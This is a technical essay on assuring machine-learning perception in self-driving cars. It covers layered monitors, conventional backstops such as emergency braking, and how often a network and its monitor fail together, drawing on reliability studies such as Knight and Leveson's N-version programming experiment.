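Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two attitudes to a learned component. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers train, test and analyse the component until they are willing to rely on it. In the dependability perspective, they rely on it as little as possible, and mainly on parts they understand. Most projects fall between the two, depending on how much the safety case relies on the learned parts. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

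The case for the dependability perspective starts from the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for some number of hours without failing, they can give it about an even chance of running that long again. Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and a billion hours of testing would take roughly 115,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore also examine the design in detail, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

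Some vehicles don't have this problem. If a drone is safe anywhere inside a permitted block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can also change a vehicle's task to suit the monitor, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own isolated track.

A car on a public road is harder to monitor, because even a conventional check on its manoeuvres usually needs a neural network to locate everything nearby. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow the first monitor to use machine learning, as long as simpler or different monitors guard it in turn, "eventually bottoming out on conventionally engineered and assured guards".

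### A cardboard box in the road

In their example, a self-driving car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake has no category for boxes, so it registers an obstruction and brakes as hard as it can. A safety layer between the two can prevent the hard braking. This layer also uses machine learning but represents the scene more crudely, so it treats the box as an unidentified object and changes lanes "just in case".

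Suppose the braking car has such a layer, which reacts when the box is 60 m away. If there is no free lane, it can slow the car at 2 m/s², a third of full braking, and stop 3.75 m short of the box. An emergency brake that accounts for the falling speed never has to act. Without the safety layer, the car would brake at full force when the box was 20.75 m away.

| Layer | Response to the box | What the safety case claims for it |
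|---|---|---|
| Main system | prepares to drive over it | nothing |
| Learned safety layer | changes lanes or slows early | it keeps emergency braking tolerably rare |
| Emergency brake | brakes at full force if the box is still ahead | it prevents the collision |

The claim for the learned layer is much weaker than a claim that it detects every obstacle. If it overlooks the box, the passengers get a jolt. The claim is also unusually easy to test, because counting how often the car's emergency brake acts doesn't require knowing the true state of the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping records of this general kind in service, such as how often a car comes within a metre of a pedestrian, as a warning that something is wrong before anyone gets hurt.

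A crude picture of the scene can be an advantage. In the Uber accident in Tempe, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading. A layer that only checked whether something solid was in the way would not have needed to classify her. However, Bloomfield and Rushby warn that credible assurance is hard to give even for a simpler learned model.

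### How much the learned layer has to carry

The learned layer can leave safety to the emergency brake only if the brake almost never fails. Otherwise the collision rate depends on both:

$$\text{collisions per hour} = \text{demands per hour} \times P(\text{brake fails} \mid \text{demand})$$

A demand is an occasion when the brake has to act to prevent a collision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one death per billion miles, which they put at around one per 10 million hours, as a possible target for self-driving cars. If the brake fails on one demand in 1,000 and, pessimistically, every failure is fatal, the other layers have to keep demands below one per 10,000 hours. The safety claim then still depends partly on the learned layer, but far less than it would if that layer worked alone.

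Both halves of this claim are practical to test. Establishing the first with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 hours without a demand, and establishing the second with the same confidence would take about 3,000 staged demands without a failure. Testing the whole car against the target would take about 30 million hours.

All of this saving comes from staging the demands. Waiting for 3,000 demands to arise naturally, at one per 10,000 hours, would again take 30 million hours. So the engineers have to assume that staged demands are as hard as real ones, which is more plausible for a radar and brakes than for a neural network. But the failure rate must hold in scenes where the first two layers fail, and those may be unusually hard for the radar as well.

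### Arrangements with and without a backstop

Nuclear power stations already use layers like these. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system is useful because it can avoid emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

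Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements for systems that use machine learning:

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and control alone | no |
| The same, with a conventional backstop | yes, if the backstop covers enough hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
| A conventional check on actions that relies on the main system's perception | no |
| The same check, with a backstop | yes |
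| A check on actions with its own learned perception | no |
| A check on actions, with several different perception systems feeding one shared model of the scene | weakly |
| The same check and shared model, with a backstop | yes |
| The same again, with several backstops for different conditions | yes, if engineers can also assure the part that chooses between them |

Every "yes" answer to whether perception monitors solve the specification problem includes a conventional backstop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of safe-distance rules that Jackson and colleagues discussed, corresponds to the check that relies on the main system's perception. If that perception misses a pedestrian, the rules cannot protect them, and only a backstop could.

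For the shared model, Bloomfield and Rushby favour software that predicts the next sensor readings from its current picture of the scene. If a vehicle it has been tracking vanishes, a slower process looks for an explanation. For instance, a white lorry that is hard to see against the clouds may be blocking the view. The car can change lanes as a precaution while the software looks for the lorry. They expect only modest confidence in such a system, which is enough for a layer that only has to reduce how often the brake is needed.

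### Keeping machine learning out of monitors

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) take a stricter approach in their safety case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, allowing machine learning in the sensor but not in the monitor. They argue that a learned monitor would be more complex, that engineers might be unable to verify its behaviour, and that some traditional ways of building confidence would no longer apply. Losing those methods would matter more for the monitor than for the sensor, because a safety case needs more confidence in the monitor.

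Bloomfield and colleagues' own examples show how hard this advice is to follow. One monitor they suggest for unfamiliar conditions uses a confidence value that the network itself learns to produce. They also list remedies for designers who do put machine learning in a monitor, such as using only algorithms simple enough to verify, or claiming a measured reliability instead of correctness.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, accept that a perception monitor may use AI because perception is so difficult without it. They call for research on checkers, including AI-based ones, that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This standard is much harder than the one the safety layer in the cardboard-box example has to meet. A learned checker without a backstop would need to meet it and, like any trained monitor,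 would need labelled errors. A checker no more reliable than the main system can still be useful if it has a good backstop and tends to fail on different scenes from the main system.

The stricter advice therefore makes most sense for the last monitor in the chain.

### Micro-ODDs and the selector

A single emergency brake will not suit every road, because one that looks far enough ahead for a motorway may react to parked cars and street furniture in a town. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose several backstops, each designed for a micro-ODD, a narrow set of driving conditions chosen so that one simple sensor and one simple response are enough. They give the example of "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". In traffic, the backstop might combine forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On an open highway, it could use cameras with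 conventional image processing to look farther ahead, and respond by slowing the car.

If all the backstops were active at once, they might cause too many false alarms, so a selector turns on the one that suits the conditions. This makes the selector part of the trusted base. At 30 m/s, the braking car needs 75 m to stop. If the selector misclassifies a motorway as slow traffic and activates a brake that responds only to obstacles within 40 m, the car hits a stationary obstacle at about 20 m/s.

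Bloomfield and Rushby say in the workshop paper that the selector will probably need machine learning itself, but in the longer report they say a conventional selector is conceivable. In both, they regard the selector's task as simple enough that the usual methods of training and testing might provide adequate confidence.

This argument is partly right. The selector only has to choose from a short list, and the right choice usually stays the same for minutes at a time, so engineers can check it against a record of each journey. Conventional instruments can also catch some of the worst mistakes. For example, a speedometer reading of 30 m/s rules out the slow-traffic setting.

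But a speedometer cannot show whether the road ahead is icy or whether children are likely to run into it. If the system uses camera data to judge these things when choosing a backstop, its last layer again depends on a learned claim about the scene. Designers could limit the damage by making the most cautious backstop the default and requiring strong evidence to turn it off, but this would bring back some of the false alarms that the selector was meant to prevent.

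### Needless, late and dangerous braking

A simple backstop, like the lidar monitor that may brake for a paper bag, will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the main system has to allow for this. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that works out a safe and efficient manoeuvre but has to choose a worse one, because the first would probably set off the emergency brake. The learned safety layer can prevent many needless stops when it has time, but if an empty box blows into the lane 15 m ahead, the emergency brake acts before the learned layer can prevent the stop.

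Hard braking can also cause an accident. Suppose a second car is following 10 m behind the braking car, both are travelling at 15 m/s, and the second driver takes one second to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the second hits the first with a speed difference of 6 m/s. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s², the same driver can avoid a collision and loses 1.5 m of the gap. An early, gentle response from the safety layer therefore also protects the people behind, but if that layer fails, their safety depends on the following driver keeping a safe distance. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous monitors that make the wider system unsafe among the standard reasons to doubt a safety case, and recommend analysing the trade-off for the whole system.

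A simple sensor may also detect the obstacle too late. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that more sophisticated perception could react earlier and more gently. That is another reason to put a learned layer in front of the backstop, but the layer does not help when it misses the obstacle. The conventional remedy is to limit the car's speed according to the backstop's range. With a range of 60 m and the usual 2 m margin, the braking car could drive at up to 26 m/s (95 km/h). If heavy rain cut the range to 30 m, the limit would fall to 18 m/s (66 km/h).

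Coverage is the more serious problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at junctions. Some harm involves no collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews. In a San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim for several yards. A forward-looking radar would not detect a person under the car.

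Bloomfield and Rushby report the contrary view that the many routes to an accident matter little at the last second, because only a few responses remain, such as braking or swerving. This is a fair point about the response, but the backstop still has to detect that one is necessary. To prevent a sideways collision, it has to notice a vehicle on the crossing road and judge whether that vehicle will stop. Before swerving, it has to establish that the next lane is free.

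Every backstop needs a safe state. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues list several possible responses, including overriding the controls briefly, continuing at reduced speed, halting, and aborting the journey. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest an "eyes closed" strategy for when all sensors fail, which for a car could mean slowing down and stopping. But stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Even a nuclear shutdown can be complex and need expert operators. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each set of conditions, and reaching it may require the perception that has just failed.

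### Emergency braking on real roads

Ordinary cars already provide evidence about emergency brakes. PARTS (2025), a partnership between carmakers and the US government, used police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. Systems designed to detect pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by only 9%. MITRE, which publishes the partnership's results, reports that a study released in November 2025 also found significant reductions in injury crashes.

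This shows that emergency braking prevents many accidents, but it is weak support for using such systems as an assured backstop. If the brake failed on half its demands, the other layers would have to keep demands below one in 5 million hours to meet the earlier target, so the safety claim would depend almost entirely on those layers. The 49% compares the crashes of cars with and without the system, and drivers may brake as well, so it is not a failure rate per demand. The crashes also result from human mistakes, which may differ from those of a neural network. Some of these systems use learned perception themselves, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, so their record is not that of a conventional backstop.

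*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes a US rule, issued in May 2024, that requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. Between 62 and 90 mph, a car may therefore comply by braking even if it still hits the vehicle ahead. At the running example's deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs 64 m to stop from 62 mph and 135 m from 90 mph. The rule sets performance requirements, so a carmaker may meet them with a neural network.

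On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Despite the title, this is a proposal open for comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

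The agency is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reports that an industry association and companies including Honda, Volkswagen and Bosch warned of more mistaken activations. They have a commercial interest in a weaker rule, but their objection matches the trade-off between tolerance and sensitivity that Jackson and colleagues described. Emergency braking still faces that trade-off after years of development in millions of cars.

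### Where the regress ends

The regress ends when a conventional sensor can detect the hazard and a simple action can remove it in time. Whether that is possible depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Does a conventional backstop end the regress? | What engineers must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| A drone leaving its permitted airspace | yes | the navigation system is accurate and the override can turn the drone back |
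| A large stationary obstacle in the lane ahead | yes, below a speed set by the sensor's range | the obstacle reflects enough signal, the brakes work, and stopping there is safe |
| A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | partly | the car is slow enough to stop once the sensor has a clear view |
| A vehicle approaching on a crossing road | not with forward braking | perception can detect the vehicle and predict whether it will stop |
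| A misread stop sign | no | the network reads the sign correctly |

For the first two hazards, the remaining assumptions are easier to state and test than a claim about images, and Bloomfield and Rushby's defence succeeds. The large obstacle matters most for the braking car, since overlooking one was the network's worst failure. For the stop sign, the learned layer cannot reduce the demands on a backstop, because there is none. If the network misreads the sign while the way is clear, nothing triggers the emergency brake, and by the time a lorry enters the junction from the side it may be too late.

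Someone also has to list the hazards the brake must respond to. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, see gaps between what engineers can show for AI-based autonomous systems and for conventional safety-critical ones. They recommend causal models of the system and its environment, partly so that engineers can argue more rigorously that their safety requirements are complete, but they expect some uncertainty to remain because both are so complex. A simple brake makes one component easier to understand but leaves the street as complex as before. Engineers can prove that the brake responds to every hazard it was designed for and still have missed one, such as a person under the car.

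## How often perception and its monitor fail together

Suppose the braking car's network overlooks one obstacle in 1,000, and a monitor with its own detector also overlooks one in 1,000. Multiplying these rates to get a joint failure rate of one in a million is correct only if the two fail independently. An unlit trailer at dusk may be hard for both to detect, and a monitor that fails in the same scenes as the network adds little protection.

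### Easy and hard scenes

Take all the scenes in which the car has to brake, and sort them into types. Let $q_i$ be the share of scenes of type $i$, $a_i$ the chance that the network overlooks the obstacle in such a scene, and $b_i$ the chance that the monitor does. Their averages over all scenes are $a$ and $b$. If the two components fail independently within each type, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_i q_i a_i b_i = ab + \sum_i q_i (a_i - a)(b_i - b)$$

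The second step holds because the last sum multiplies out to $\sum_i q_i a_i b_i - ab$. This is the covariance of the two failure chances, and it is positive if scenes that are harder than average for the network tend to be harder than average for the monitor too.

A small share of hard scenes is enough to make the covariance dominate:

| Type of scene | Share of scenes | Network fails | Monitor fails | Joint failures per million scenes of all types |
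|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| all | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 100 |

Multiplying the average miss rates of the network and the monitor gives about 1.2 joint failures per million scenes. The true figure is about 100, some 83 times higher, so claiming 1.2 in the safety case would be a mistake. The monitor overlooks only 0.11% of all obstacles but about 9% of those the network overlooks, because 91% of the network's failures happen in hard scenes. The monitor is still worth having, since it cuts undetected failures from about 1,100 per million scenes to 100.

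The components may also fail together within a scene type, so sorting scenes into types doesn't settle how often they fail together. If they failed in exactly the same scenes, there would be 1,099 joint failures per million and the monitor would be useless, but the failure rates in the table would not change. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add a second covariance term for this effect. They expect it to be positive in most cases, so they treat the sum over types as the best figure anyone may claim, not as an estimate.

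Engineers can avoid estimating either covariance by testing the monitor on the network's own errors. The rate at which both fail is always the network's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that the monitor misses, and that share already reflects any dependence between them. A monitor's score on a general benchmark cannot replace this test, which needs hundreds of labelled errors from scenes in the proportions that the car will meet.

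### Programs by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem decades before neural perception. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Its advocates assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

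Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program passed its own set of 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

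Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed only 936 times in all, but those included all 323 of program 8's failures. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it shared only 36 of them with program 8. As a check on program 8, it would have exposed 287 of the 323 errors. Program 20, though about ten times as reliable as program 22, would have exposed an error only where its wrong answer differed from program 8's.

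The programmers shared mistakes that different people easily make. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

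The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the pair responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Diversity still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in the same data, groups of three programs taking a majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

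People are now trying N-version programming again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with many at once. If one model writes all the versions, that may be another source of shared mistakes.

### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain results like these with a simple model. Imagine every program that programmers might write for a given task. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of these programs that fail on input $x$, which measures how difficult that input is. Now pick two programs at random, independently of each other. On any one input, the chance that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, it is

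$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which cannot be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. When one program fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never communicate.

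In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) allow the two programs to be developed by different methods. What is difficult under one method may be easy under the other, so the variance becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Suppose dark scenes are hard for the network, snowy scenes are hard for the monitor, and no scene is both dark and snowy. With the same failure chances as in the table, both fail in 0.2 scenes per million, about a sixth as many as independence would give.

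Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system. They also warn that a very different method may produce much less reliable programs, which can outweigh the benefit of the difference. But two methods that are each second-rate can make the better pair. A designer who chooses a monitor by its accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong one, as programs 20 and 22 illustrate.

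### Networks trained on similar data

Eckhardt and Lee's model fits neural networks at least as well as it fits programmers. Two networks trained by the same recipe on the same data, from different random starting points, really are independent draws from one population. On average, such pairs must fail together more often than independent failures would imply, unless every scene is equally hard, in which case the rates are equal.

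Some scenes are harder than others. In the 2025 study by Watson and colleagues, the taxiing network TaxiNet got the heading wrong in 8.75% of bright images and 46.13% of dark ones. If two networks had these error rates and half the images were dark, both would be wrong on 11.0% of images, even if their errors were independent within each kind of lighting. Multiplying their average error rates would give only 7.5%. Lighting alone therefore raises the rate of joint failure by nearly half, without counting anything else that makes an image difficult.

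Recent tests also suggest that a perception monitor can fail where it is needed most. When Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor screened ordinary photographs, the share of people overlooked was 57% lower in the images it accepted than in all the images. It was only 16% lower in rain, snow or fog, and 7% lower on cartoons, sketches and other unusual images.

The detector performed worst on the unusual images, and the monitor helped least there. Weather, however, barely changed the detector's performance but removed most of the monitor's benefit, so the scenes that are hard for a monitor can differ from those that are hard for the detector.

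In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, heavy noise also weakened the model-scope monitor, but extreme brightness did not. None of these studies trained two perception networks on the same data and counted their joint errors, so they give no general estimate of how strongly such errors correlate.

The training data and sensors that the components share still indicate where to look for joint failures. If the training data contains no unlit trailers, a network and a monitor trained on it are both untested on them, and a different network design does not supply the missing images. Shared sensors are worse in one respect, because more training data cannot help either component when glare hides the trailer from the only camera.

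Shared features, meaning the network's internal values, can help or hinder a monitor. A box monitor that uses only the late layers cannot detect a trailer that the earlier layers have already represented as ordinary road. But those same values may also indicate that the network is performing poorly, and Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor did better with them than without them. The goal is therefore a monitor that is most sensitive where the network is weakest, rather than one that is totally separate from it, and access to the internal values may help achieve that.

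### When further training weakens the monitor

Perception and its monitor should fail together less often if the monitor uses a different sensor and no machine learning. The monitor's benefit can still vary, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They simulated a car in which one neural network handled everything from perception to steering. The monitor tracked objects using lidar and conventional software, and braked if an object came within stopping distance.

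They saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed it and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but never cause one. The second and fifth controllers were the two safest without the monitor:

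| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

On average, the fifth controller crashed 31% less often than the second when driving without the monitor, but 13% more often with it. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, though the differences in all four comparisons are in the same direction.

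Part of the explanation is that the controller learned to avoid crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. That lowers the share of crashes the monitor prevents without adding any. For total crashes to rise, the fifth controller must also have got into more situations per kilometre that the monitor could not handle.

If engineers had measured the monitor with the second controller and assumed it would prevent the same share of crashes with the fifth, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual rate was 0.174.

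The simulated car was very immature, crashing every few kilometres, and all five controllers came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. Training did not always make the monitored car less safe. With the monitor, the fifth controller was still safer than the first.

Even so, the result undermines the convenient way engineers hoped to test a layered architecture that ends in a backstop brake, which was to measure how often the brake fails on staged demands and multiply that by the rate of demands. The brake's failure rate depends on which demands the main system produces, and an update can change those demands. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is far more work than testing each alone.

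### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is safe. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. Channel A is complex and fails occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. Let $p_A$ be the chance that A fails on a given demand, and $p_B$ the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

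1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance of system failure is at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of B's whole design, the same on every demand. Given $p_A$ and $p_B$, a failure of A on one demand reveals nothing about it, so the two probabilities multiply.

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

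The bound is pessimistic because it treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does. It needs no covariance term, since a hard scene can make A more likely to fail but does not affect whether B's design is perfect. For the same reason, the bound still applies after engineers update A. They have to measure $p_A$ again, but $p_B$ stays the same.

The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is perfect, while the backup is hard-wired and much simpler. For a system of this kind, Littlewood and Rushby consider it plausible that the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and that the backup has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, which gives a product of 1 in 100,000.

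They then add another 1 in 100,000 for causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements, which doubles the total. This allowance also covers the possibility that a failure of A in testing makes the assessors wonder whether the developers understood the task, and so lose confidence in B as well.

For a monitor that shares equipment with the system it checks, the formula gains a term:

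$$\text{rate of undetected failures} \le M + F_A \times p_B$$

Here $F_A$ is the main system's failure rate and $M$ is the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. Suppose the braking car's network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a fault in a camera they share makes both fail once in a million hours. The bound is then 1.1 failures per million hours, of which the camera accounts for 1. Proving the monitor perfect would remove only the remaining 0.1, so giving the monitor a separate sensor would help more.

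### Perfect at what?

A channel can be called perfect only relative to a statement of what it must do. To justify a small $p_B$, Littlewood and Rushby look for a formal specification, good reason to believe that it captures the properties critical to safety, proof that the software meets it, and tests without a single failure. A learned perception monitor has no formal specification, and it usually fails some tests. Once it has missed one error, it is certainly imperfect, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is no better than the network's own failure rate. The monitor may still catch most errors, but only measurement can establish that.

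This is a strong argument for simple backstops, but even a backstop that works perfectly can check the wrong thing. In May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. An onboard monitor checked for faults in a data bus, which carries readings between the aircraft's systems, by testing whether the data was physically plausible. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

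The monitor worked exactly as its designers had specified. As Littlewood and Rushby write, "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". They add that the link between a property and the event it stands for is more reliable in some situations than in others. The link therefore has a failure rate, which can vary from scene to scene, and cannot be classed simply as perfect or imperfect.

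The lidar certificate has both parts. Once engineers correct the height limit, its checking program is short enough that they could plausibly claim it perfectly tests whether the points cover the frame. But whether a covered frame means a clear road depends on the scene. A glass barrier, for example, may defeat both the lidar and the camera network. Covariance therefore still matters, but engineers now need to examine it for a short list of materials and weather conditions instead of every possible image. They can set up glass barriers on a test track and count how often both the network and the certificate treat the road as clear.
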